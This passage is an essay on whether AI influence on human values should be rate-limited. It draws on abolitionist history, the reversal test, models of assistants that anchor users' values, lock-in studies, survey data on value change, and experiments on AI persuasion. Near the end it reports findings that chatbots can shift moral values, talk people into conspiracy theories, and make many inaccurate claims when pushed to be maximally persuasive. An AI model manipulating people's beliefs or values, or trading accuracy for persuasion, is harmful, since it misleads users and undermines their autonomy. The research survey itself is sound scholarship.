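Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, but in 1824 its West Indian colonies still held some 800,000 people in slavery. Most abolitionists wanted to free them gradually. Elizabeth Heyrick, in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824), wanted to free them at once, and asked who could calculate the suffering a delay would add. Each year of delay meant roughly another 800,000 person-years of slavery. Under the plans abolitionists had recently put to Parliament, only the descendants of those enslaved would have gone free. Heyrick thought relief should go first to those who had suffered most.

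The gradualists said that slavery had left its victims unfit for sudden freedom. Heyrick replied that nobody thinks a man should be freed from a shark's jaws gradually. As evidence, she reported that the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson had studied the conduct of more than 500,000 freed people, many of them freed suddenly, and had not found one case of bad behaviour. Clarkson was not a neutral observer, but the slaveholders were much less neutral. People who say that others cannot cope with rapid change should also have to produce evidence, especially if the present arrangement suits them.

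Heyrick also thought that delay could prevent a change. She argued that moral outrage is intense but brief, so the slaveholders only had to gain time, and that talk of gradual emancipation would breed "gradual indifference". This suggests that a rate limit could prevent some improvements as well as postpone others. Suppose that reports of a massacre would raise public concern for the victims by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and that concern then fades as people forget. Under a cap of 2 points a year, people might forget the reports before they were concerned enough to act. But the same cap would hold back a sudden wave of hatred, so the argument depends on how often sudden shifts are improvements.

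Martin Luther King wrote *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963) in reply to eight clergymen who had called his campaign against segregation "unwise and untimely". He wrote that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". He was especially frustrated by moderates who accepted his goal but thought they could set the "timetable for another man's freedom". Like Heyrick, he mocked people who were waiting for a "more convenient season". A limit on how fast AI shifts values would also be a timetable, possibly set by people who would not have to wait themselves.

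### Slow laws and slow changes of heart

Heyrick and King were mostly asking people to act on values they already professed. Heyrick's readers applauded arguments against slavery but kept buying sugar that enslaved people had grown. King's moderates said they agreed with him. A limit on how fast values change would not have stopped either group from acting immediately, so both writers' complaints apply more directly to delays in changing the law than to slow changes in values.

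Slow changes in public values can delay laws. Suppose Parliament would have abolished slavery once half the public firmly opposed it, and 30 per cent already did. If opposition had grown by 4 percentage points a year, abolition would have taken five years. At 2 points a year it would have taken ten, and enslaved people would together have spent another 4 million years in slavery.

Public opinion can also follow changes in the law. Heyrick's own remedy needed neither Parliament nor a majority. She claimed slavery would end if one in ten people in Britain gave up West Indian sugar, and she expected the boycott to spread from house to house.

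### The reversal test

Values already change because of schooling, wars, newspapers and the deaths of older generations. Anyone who wants to stop AI from speeding up this change should be able to say whether slowing it below its present pace would be an improvement. If it would, values are already changing too fast, and AI is only part of the problem. If not, the present pace happens to be about the best possible, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

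The philosophers Bostrom and Ord devised this challenge in *The Reversal Test* (2006) to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. In each group, about 60 per cent preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had, and under 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

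Bostrom and Ord applied their test to people who think raising human intelligence would do harm but would not want to lower it either. They must believe that intelligence is now at a local optimum, a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Most quantities have few such points, so anyone who thinks the present level is one of them needs to explain why.

Some supporters of a limit pass the test easily. Hanson thinks values have changed too fast for centuries, so he can consistently want less change than there is now. Others could appeal to the burden of transition. The United States may be right to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better, because switching is expensive. Bostrom and Ord think this is a weak reason to refuse greater intelligence, since society would bear the burden once and keep the benefit for good. It is a better reason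 to refuse faster value change, because society would bear the burden of adjusting every year.

Supporters of a limit could also argue that faster change is riskier. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes unexpected gains, so it favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger. The losses may well be larger where mistakes are hard to undo. But if the best pace depends on how quickly people notice their mistakes, the best pace for people with AI is probably different from the pace that suited people without it.

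Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain an optimum. It is hard to explain why a pace 10 per cent faster and a pace 10 per cent slower would both be worse than today's, since today's pace would have to be close to the best one by coincidence. No such coincidence is needed to believe that values should not change 120 times as fast, as the woman's did. The test therefore counts against a limit that would hold value change at exactly its present speed, but hardly against one that would rule out only extreme speeds.

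Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test accounts for drawbacks and risks. They imagine a poison in the water supply that would make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a therapy that permanently offsets the loss. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence is about to rise above its old level. Hardly anyone would put the poison back to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

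The same test can be applied to values by imagining longer lives. If medicine doubled adult life from 60 years to 120, new generations would replace old ones half as fast, and people might use AI assistants to keep society's values changing at the old pace. If lifespans then fell back, many would probably switch the assistants off rather than accept faster change, in which case the test doesn't support a faster pace. Bostrom and Ord accept such a result for height, where people might reasonably take growth hormone to prevent a fall in the average and stop once the threat had passed.

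### Assistants that hold people to their past values

AI may itself slow value change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published in July 2026 by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind, models assistants that learn what their users care about and then pull the users back towards it.

The model treats values as positions in a space. V is the user's position, M is where the assistant believes the user to be, and E is the position that would serve the user best in present social conditions. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, the update rule for each step is:

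V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

Learning from experience moves the user a fraction w of the way towards the best position. The assistant's influence moves the user a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, and the assistant corrects a fraction λ of the error in that picture. The picture is always somewhat out of date because the assistant learns from the past.

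Meanwhile E drifts by a distance v at each step. In the long run all three move at this speed, and the user trails E by a constant distance. The assistant's picture trails the user by v/λ, because only then does its correction equal v. It therefore pulls the user back by αv/λ at each step. The user's learning has to overcome this pull and also keep up with the drift, so w × lag = v + αv/λ, which gives:

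lag = (α + λ)/(λw) × v

The table uses the model's default values for learning (w = 0.05) and drift (v = 0.002). The second row also uses the default values for the assistant.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | User's lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0.04 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.048 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 100 |

The default assistant doubles the lag. Updating its picture five times as fast removes most of that increase, but any pull still makes the lag longer than it would be without AI.

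In this version of the model, the assistant does not slow change in the long run, because the user ends up moving as fast as the environment, only further behind it. Change does slow in an extension where institutions also follow people's values, because people and institutions then hold each other back. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions move towards people's values as readily as people learn from their surroundings, society changes half as fast as the outside pressures on it when there is no AI influence, and a third as fast with the default assistants.

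Companies could also hold values in place by training assistants on a fixed set of principles. Suppose the circumstances of two groups favour opposite values, at +1 and −1 on a scale where the principles sit at 0. If the principles influence people as strongly as their own experience does, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

Tomašev and colleagues also tested sudden shocks. When they moved E by 0.8 in a single step, populations whose assistants had a stronger pull took longer to regain 90 per cent of their earlier wellbeing. In a harsher test, they moved E by 1.5 after 30 of 150 steps. Users whose assistants had a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while the values of those with a stronger pull (α = 0.5) stayed badly mismatched with E. These users kept using their assistants heavily, because people in the model judge an assistant by how well it matches their own values, and theirs still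 did. It would help if an assistant reduced its pull whenever its user fell behind, but it would also have to update its picture of the user faster, or the old picture would pull the user back later.

These results depend on the assumption that a changing environment determines which values work best. By that measure, a planter's son in Jamaica who came to hate slavery was moving away from the values that served him. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not separate useful changes from harmful ones, such as the erosion of human rights, and that strong anchoring might protect people from the latter. In their model, every user has an assistant and nobody is born or dies, so it leaves out cohort replacement. They also did not measure α, and nobody knows its value for a real assistant.

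### Whether AI locks values in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could stop a whole population's views from changing. Chatbots learn what people believe, repeat it authoritatively, and then learn it again from people who are now more certain of it. Qiu and colleagues fear that this could end in value lock-in, where one set of ideas crowds out the rest.

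In one mathematical model, an AI and many users try to estimate a quantity. The users treat the AI's answer as new evidence, although it already includes their own guesses, so they count those guesses twice. Each user gives the AI's view a weight *a* relative to her own, and the AI gives each user's view a weight *b*. The group becomes confident of a false answer whenever the number of users × *a* × *b* is greater than 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the truth. If both weights rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the group never finds it. This result concerns beliefs that can be true or false, so it applies only loosely to values.

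Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played both 100 people, with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and an expert who summarised everyone's opinions and announced the summary. On all four topics, including whether a falling population would be good for the young, the simulated people ended up close together near one extreme. The simulation differs from real life, where people rarely consult the same source 200 times without hearing from anyone else. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, before it settled. Values may therefore change fast before they get stuck, in which case a rate limit might delay lock-in rather than cause it.

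Evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in a year of messages from 167,062 people to OpenAI's GPT models. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three updates, which fits the hypothesis, since the updated versions had presumably been trained on newer human data. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and are not certain why variety dropped, since people may simply have worked out what the chatbot was good for.

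Later studies have tested parts of the loop. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a rule while talking to an AI agent. Evidence that merely confirmed their guesses could leave them with beliefs far from the truth. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots gave 336 people the same facts about American defence spending, framed in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. People moved towards the chatbot's view when the framing matched their values, and tended to move away from it when it did not. If this is common, people may become more settled in the values they started with whether a chatbot agrees with them or challenges them.

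*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates recommender systems that learn from their users' choices. In every case, what each user consumed became less varied over time. Including people in groups of AIs may reduce such effects. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on revising stories in which AI-only groups lost variety, while groups of people and AIs balanced variety and creativity better.

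None of this research follows the whole loop, in which people influenced by AI produce the data that trains the next AI. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), that loop remains unstudied and its long-run effects are unknown. AI also does not always keep people's values as they are. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a chatbot changed people's moral values when researchers instructed it to.

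### Communities that freeze their values

Fear of rapid change could lead people to deliberately keep their values fixed. Parents who want to shield their children from mainstream culture now have to vet every book, find other textbooks and live near families who agree with them, and the children usually discover the wider world anyway. AI could do most of this work. It could write gripping novels that never question the family's faith, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and alert the parents when a child first shows signs of doubt.

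Isolation would also be easier to maintain. If AI produced enough wealth to give everyone an income, the children would not need an education that employers recognised. If medicine greatly extended life, the elders who made the rules might still be enforcing them centuries later. In one scenario, Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 still learn that God made the earth only a few thousand years ago. Their ancestors might have been reasonable to fear the outside world if it was full of AI systems that had learned to capture attention and manipulate people.

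A long reflection would be of little use to people who had decided in advance what to conclude. Many people care more about a particular conviction than about believing what they would believe if they were better informed, though an optimist might answer that they would want their beliefs to follow the evidence if they thought about it carefully. Yet if an AI told a congregation that open inquiry would lead them to lose their faith, they might well give up the inquiry or find another AI.

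Opponents of a limit can take this as a warning about any tool that slows value change, because a community could strengthen it until it blocked all change. But the scenario also supports a moderate limit. If AI systems changed outsiders' values more slowly, the congregation would have less to fear and less reason to shut the outsiders out. Others should probably respect the choice of adults who joined the frozen community freely and can leave, but an eight-year-old there has made no such choice. Feinberg's right to an open future would give her a claim to hear about evolution.

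### Limiting AI without limiting people

A limit on AI influence need not limit the changes people make themselves. Such a limit would not have restricted Heyrick's pamphlet, which its American publisher credited in 1838 with converting Britain's leading abolitionists from gradual to immediate abolition. King could still have marched, and the father's daughter could have asked him herself why her brother deserved more. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, the limit would also help people keep up with a changing world. Halving the assistant's pull from 0.1 to 0.05 would cut the default lag from 0.08 to 0.06.

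This reply works only if the limit compares the user's values with what they would have been without the AI, so that holding her back also counts as influence. Comparing her values with her own past values would be easier, but an assistant required to keep that difference small would resist every change in them, including those she reached by herself. The rule would then increase the assistant's influence on her instead of limiting it.

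The line between AI influence and human influence will also blur as people learn about the world through AI. In another extension of the model, the user sees her surroundings partly through the assistant's old picture of her. If half of what she learns comes that way, the default lag grows from 0.08 to 0.18. A campaigner like Heyrick today might draft her pamphlet with one assistant, and most of her readers might ask another to summarise it. If the summary changed their minds in an evening, a regulator would have to decide whether she or the AI had persuaded them. If it decided the AI had, the limit on the pace of change would delay freedom for the people she was trying to help.

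## How fast values change without AI, and whether fast change turns out worse

To tell whether AI had sped up a change in people's values, regulators would need to know how fast values change without AI. They would also need evidence that fast changes turn out worse than slow ones, because a limit that delays improvements without protecting anyone would be hard to defend.

### How stable adults' values are

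Researchers can measure how stable people's values are with a panel study, which asks the same people the same questions years apart. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. In each of seven surveys, participants rated the importance of 36 things, such as an exciting life or family security, and the researchers combined these ratings into measures of nine of the ten types of value in Schwartz's scheme. They then calculated rank-order stability, a correlation that equals 1 if everyone keeps the same place relative to everyone else and 0 if people's earlier places don't predict their later ones. It averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years.

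Noise probably accounts for most of the gap between these correlations and 1, since people tick slightly different boxes on different days. If real change alone had lowered the correlation to 0.53 in two years, the same rate of change would have lowered it to about 0.02 after twelve. If instead noise lowers every correlation by the same proportion and people's true values drift steadily, the two figures imply a true correlation of about 0.98 from one year to the next and about 0.80 over twelve years. This is a rough estimate, and a correlation is not the same as the share of their values that a person keeps. Still, it suggests that the slow changer in the earlier example, who kept 98 per cent a year, is a fairly ordinary adult.

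Other panel studies also found that values are stable. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people, aged 20 to 28, three times at four-year intervals. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. These correlations are higher than the Dutch ones, even though the people were younger and the gaps longer, perhaps because the questionnaire was less noisy. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and found that their priorities were highly stable. The exception was women's conservation values, such as security and tradition, which were most stable at age 50 and less stable afterwards.

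Rank-order stability does not capture shifts that everyone shares, so Leijen and colleagues also modelled the average importance of each value. Among Millennials, whose average age was about 21 at the start, the importance of an exciting life fell by roughly 0.55 scale points in twelve years, compared with about 0.17 among Baby Boomers. Pleasure and comfort mattered much more to the youngest generation than to the oldest, but did not become more or less important within any generation.

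Leijen and colleagues conclude that age differences in values come mainly from differences between generations, though values also change somewhat in young adulthood. Smallenbroek and Stanciu reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same Dutch panel in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*. Among 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, they found few differences between generations, and values kept changing until late adulthood. The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement. Leijen and colleagues kept only the 24 per cent who had answered every survey, and people who stay in a survey for twelve years may lead steadier lives than those who drop out.

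The normal pace of change therefore depends on a person's age and on which value is measured. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes an analysis of German data from the early 1990s in which family mattered most to people at around 30 and less by 60. Later surveys did not show this decline, but career success mattered less with age in all of the surveys, so the woman who put her career first at seventy changed in an unusual direction as well as unusually fast.

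### Lasting changes and passing ones

Someone who gives a new answer to a survey question may have changed her mind for good, or may drift back to her old answer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, call lasting change "active updating". They contrast it with "settled dispositions", in which people form stable views early in life and their answers fluctuate around those views. A third survey can help distinguish the two. If people have updated, their second answers predict their third better than their first answers do. If their views are settled, the first and second answers predict the third equally well.

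Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, put to the same people three times over four years. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first survey and the second. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. The rate of lasting change over two years was similarly low for most questions and never exceeded 5 per cent, and 75 questions showed no lasting change.

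On some questions, younger people changed their minds more than older people. There was no evidence of lasting change after age 30 in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. But older people were more likely than younger ones to change their minds about whether ageing parents should live with their children, presumably because the question had become a practical one.

The method is poorly suited to detecting AI influence for two reasons. Noise makes views look more settled than they are. And if everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, the model's intercept would absorb the shift and the method would not detect it. AI assistants that all leaned the same way might cause such a shift.

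Later work has qualified the earlier findings without overturning them. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that change within people is common but generally small. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that long-running panels have found changes after major life transitions, which a four-year study could easily miss.

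People seem to expect even less change in themselves than they undergo. In "The End of History Illusion" (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. The illusion also affected what they would pay for concerts, on average $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform today.

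Some of this gap may come from memory, because people can exaggerate how different they used to be. If the illusion is real, it is a problem for letting users choose their own rate limit, because someone who expects to change very little would probably set the limit below the pace at which she would have changed anyway.

### How fast societies change

*Cultural Churn* measures how far a country's whole pattern of values shifts between waves of the World Values Survey, using data from 71 countries between 1989 and 2022. Its index, taken from population genetics, is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that lies between two surveys rather than among the people in each one. According to the *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn*, the American average is 0.014, so nearly 99 per cent of the variation is among Americans answering at about the same time. Canada scored 0.004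 on its one available interval, and Egypt averaged 0.075. In some countries, the shift over several years was as large as the difference between two nations.

Much of this change has a consistent direction. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart, 2017) builds on evidence that economic and physical security leads people away from materialist values and makes them more favourable to important social changes. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson) compared norms in 90 societies with data from twenty years earlier and found that they had become more permissive overall, but less so towards the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A baseline for value change without AI would have to include this trend.

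A country's overall score can also be low while opinion on one subject is changing fast. America's lowest score, 0.008, is for the period between its 2006 and 2011 surveys, when support for same-sex marriage was rising quickly.

### Same-sex marriage in the United States

In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld (2017) compared hundreds of questions that two national surveys had repeated over at least ten years, and found that approval of same-sex marriage had changed more, and faster, than any other American attitude they measured. It rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016, or 1.7 percentage points a year. By contrast, support for legal abortion for a poor woman who could not afford more children fell from 48.9 to 43.9 per cent over 44 years, or about 0.1 points a year.

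Rosenfeld left out some questions whose subject had changed. The share of Americans who thought the country should have stayed out of Vietnam rose from 22.5 to 56.9 per cent between 1964 and 1972, or 4.3 points a year. But the war was also going worse, so people could have changed their answers that fast without changing their values.

The latest figures come from Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Gallup words its question differently from the General Social Survey, so the table lists the two series separately.

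| Survey | Period | Support for same-sex marriage | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 1988 to 2008 | 11.6% to 39% | +1.4 |
| General Social Survey | 2008 to 2016 | 39% to 59.2% | +2.5 |
| Gallup | 1996 to 2022 | 27% to 71% | +1.7 |
| Gallup | 2023 to 2026 | 71% to 65% | −2.0 |
| Gallup, Republicans only | 2022 to 2026 | 55% to 37% | −4.5 |

Researchers separate cohort replacement from changed minds by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next. If support for same-sex marriage rises among Americans born in 1950, the arrival of younger people can't be the cause. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, report that earlier studies found change within cohorts much more important than replacement. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed only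 about a third of the change in attitudes toward same-sex marriage to replacement. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), a study of 13,483 adults, also found that the rise came mainly from changes among people of all ages.

If Baunach's estimate that cohort replacement accounted for a third of the change holds for the whole rise from 1988 to 2016, replacement added about 0.6 points a year and people changing their minds added about 1.1. At that rate, replacement alone would have taken 84 years to produce the same rise, instead of 28. The large contribution from people changing their minds makes this case unusual. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in people's views on all six of their questions about gay rights, whereas support for legalising marijuana, which also rose considerably, seems to have grown mainly through cohort replacement.

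People changed their minds about gay rights partly because of whom they knew. Rosenfeld points to the large numbers of gay men and lesbians who came out in the 1990s, and to Bill Clinton's promises during the 1992 presidential campaign. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* describes a 2013 poll in which about a third of those who had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone gay. Kiley and Vaisey add that intense public attention helped, and that few issues can get that much attention at once. AI assistants might allow more issues to get it, since they can discuss a different issue with every user.

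### Whether fast changes last

Support has fallen recently, but Americans have kept 38 of the 44 points they gained between 1996 and 2022. Gallup finds most of the decline among Republicans and none among Democrats, 87 per cent of whom are still in favour. Democrats had moved further in the same years, so if fast change made attitudes fragile, Democrats should have lost ground too. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, which could explain why it was mostly among Republicans.

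The Republican figures may also exaggerate how many people changed their minds. Gallup asks a new sample each year, so some of the fall could come from supporters of same-sex marriage leaving the party and opponents joining it.

Institutions can preserve a change even when public support for it falls. The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* reports that lawmakers in at least 11 states recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, most of which made little progress. There were proposals to protect same-sex marriage in a similar number of states.

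Some rapid changes in values have lasted, but philosophers may have chosen these examples because they lasted. In *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues note that Appiah's three cases, which include the end of duelling and of Chinese foot-binding, all moved with "astonishing speed". Robert Baker, who allows that a moral revolution may take many generations, associates such revolutions with new customs, rules or laws. A rapid change that collapsed before producing any of these would probably not count as a revolution. Klenk and colleagues suggest that a moral revolution can develop slowly even when behaviour changes suddenly, so its speed also depends on when we say it began.

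Deliberative polls come closer to an experiment. The political scientist James Fishkin invented them to find out what a representative group of citizens would think if they had time and good information. Participants answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, spend a few days discussing it with one another and experts, and then answer the survey again. In 2019, "America in One Room" brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend. Many changed their views, and on immigration Republicans moved a long way towards Democrats. About a year later, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote.

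This shows that a few days can have effects that last a year. The new opinions may not all have lasted, though, because people can vote differently after becoming more interested in politics. Participants also had balanced information and nobody trying to sell them anything. Someone who cares only about the method of influence would approve of those conditions. And participants were discussing policies, which people can reconsider without changing their values.

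### Regret and resentment

There is much less evidence about regret. Pollsters ask whether people support same-sex marriage, but seldom ask those who changed their minds whether they wish they had taken longer. The reasons people gave in 2013 for changing their minds do not sound regretful. Some cited knowing someone gay, and about a quarter mentioned growing older, becoming more open or thinking about the issue more. But like Saul, they were judging the change by the view they held after it.

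Researchers have studied resentment more, mostly as political backlash. In "Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes" (2016), Benjamin Bishin and colleagues ran online experiments, examined responses to real events, and found no backlash against gay-rights victories, even among groups already inclined to dislike gay people. Kranjac and Wagmiller cite a study by Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay in which people in states that legalised same-sex unions or marriages were much more likely to become more accepting than to become less accepting.

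A sudden change in the law does not necessarily change people's values suddenly. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people five times around the time the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans had become more supportive, but their own attitudes had not changed. The absence of backlash against a ruling is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to a rapid change in their own values, or their children's.

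Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found something like backlash in about a million responses collected over twelve years. Bias against gay people was already falling before states legalised same-sex marriage, and fell faster afterwards. But in states that never passed such a law, bias rose after the federal ruling. *Culture Isn't a Fossil, It's a Fistfight* describes research by Brian Wheaton, which found that the share of men who supported gender equality dropped by 15 percentage points after their state passed the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equality between the sexes.

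Speed is hard to blame for either reaction. In each state, same-sex marriage became legal on a particular day, whether or not the state had chosen it. States differed in who made the decision, and probably also in how far the new law was from what local people believed. People may resent an outside court's decision however long it takes. The Equal Rights Amendment passed through elected state legislatures, which suggests that local approval does not always prevent a reaction, but men could also have objected to its content.

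### Whether people mind the pace itself

One prominent explanation of populism is that socially liberal values spread as generations replaced one another, until people with traditional values went from a majority to a minority and felt that respect for their way of life was rapidly eroding. They object to the direction of change and the loss of their majority as well as the pace. Traditionalists might be just as angry if they had lost their majority over sixty years instead of thirty, though fewer of those who remembered having it would still be alive.

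Research on immigration separates pace from distance better. In "Politicized Places" (2010), political scientist Daniel Hopkins used surveys from 1992 to 2009 to study where Americans turned against nearby immigrants. Hostility was most likely where the number of immigrants had risen suddenly while national politicians were talking about immigration. A large immigrant population that had built up gradually did not have the same effect. This is some of the best evidence that people react to speed itself, but the change was in their neighbours rather than in values, and their reaction depended on what politicians said.

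Workplace studies show why the separation is difficult. Alannah Rafferty and Mark Griffin (2006) asked employees how often their organisation changed, how deeply the changes affected it, and how well managers had planned them. The three perceptions were related to uncertainty, job satisfaction and wanting to leave in different ways, so it was right to measure them separately. But they were also correlated with one another, so employees who complain that things are changing too fast may partly mean that the changes are too big or badly planned.

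Comparisons between countries do not clearly show that fast value change does damage. In the data behind *Cultural Churn*, values shifted more in countries where schooling, incomes and life expectancy were rising faster. Prosperity may speed up value change and also hide any harm that change does. The collapse of communism is a harsher test. During the 1990s, Czech values shifted twice as far as Russian values (scores of 0.060 and 0.030), though over a somewhat longer interval. Yet Russian men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, while Czechs began to live longer. Values shifted even further in Latvia and Belarus, however, and death rates rose there. In all four countries, jobs, alcohol and health care probably affected mortality far more than the speed of value change did.

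### How to separate pace from distance

Existing surveys could provide a first test of whether fast changes in opinion are less durable. Rosenfeld's collection includes 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey alone. Researchers could pair questions on which opinion moved equally far, say by 15 points, but over five years for one and twenty for the other, and then check which shift had partly reversed ten years later. Any difference might not be due to speed, because the fast changes would probably also have had more publicity and fiercer opponents.

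An experiment could remove these differences. Researchers could recruit people who want to rethink how much of their lives to give to work. One group would have the same twelve hours of conversation with the same AI assistant, in the same order, but each person would be randomly assigned to have them within a week or spread over a year. A second group would have only three hours, with the same two schedules assigned at random. The researchers could then estimate the effect of pace at each amount of conversation, and see whether that effect grew as people's values moved further.

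Researchers would need to wait at least a year after the slow group finished, then ask how much of the shift remained, whether participants wished they had never taken part, and what their families thought. If 30 per cent of the slow group and 40 per cent of the fast group wished they had not taken part, about 360 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably.

The slow group would also have lived through an extra year between the first conversation and the last. To control for this, another group could wait and have all twelve hours in the final week of that year. If they did as well as the slow group, the benefit would have come from being a year older, or from having longer to think about taking part. If they did worse, spacing out the conversations would have helped.

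Such an experiment could not show what fast change does to a community, because participants would go home to people whose values had stayed much the same. Researchers would have to vary the pace across whole towns, perhaps by persuading a company to introduce an AI assistant gradually in some and all at once in others. They would also have to interview both grandparents and grandchildren.

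## How far AI systems move people's beliefs and values

Limiting the pace of value change would be pointless if AI hardly changed anyone's values. Experiments have shown that a few minutes with an AI system can change which facts people believe, which policies they support and how they plan to vote, but far fewer experiments have measured whether AI changes people's values.

People can change their opinions without changing what they care about. A man who opposes a nuclear power station for his children's sake may come to support it for the same reason if a chatbot convinces him that the coal plant it would replace is more dangerous.

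### Factual beliefs and policy attitudes

In "Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. After conversations of about eight minutes, belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and it had not recovered two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that facts could not change such beliefs because the beliefs met emotional needs. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

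The largest experiments so far measured opinions on policy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than a control group. GPT-4.5 moved people about 50 per cent further through conversation than with a 200-word message.

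Hackenburg and colleagues compared several things that might make a model more persuasive. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the tuning developers do after a model's main training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. Models told to recast the issue in terms of the listener's own moral values did worse than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could.

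This suggests that most participants changed their minds as the man with the power station did, by coming to believe new facts. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about how easily AI changes values. They are still relevant, because someone who comes to believe that her friends exploit her may in time care less about friendship.

An AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30 per cent of its checkable claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average condition. The errors seem to come from making so many claims. When told to make things up, one model became less accurate but no more persuasive.

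A second team led by Kobi Hackenburg compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The humans included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. So slowing a conversation down can make it less persuasive, but it also gives the listener less information, including less that is true.

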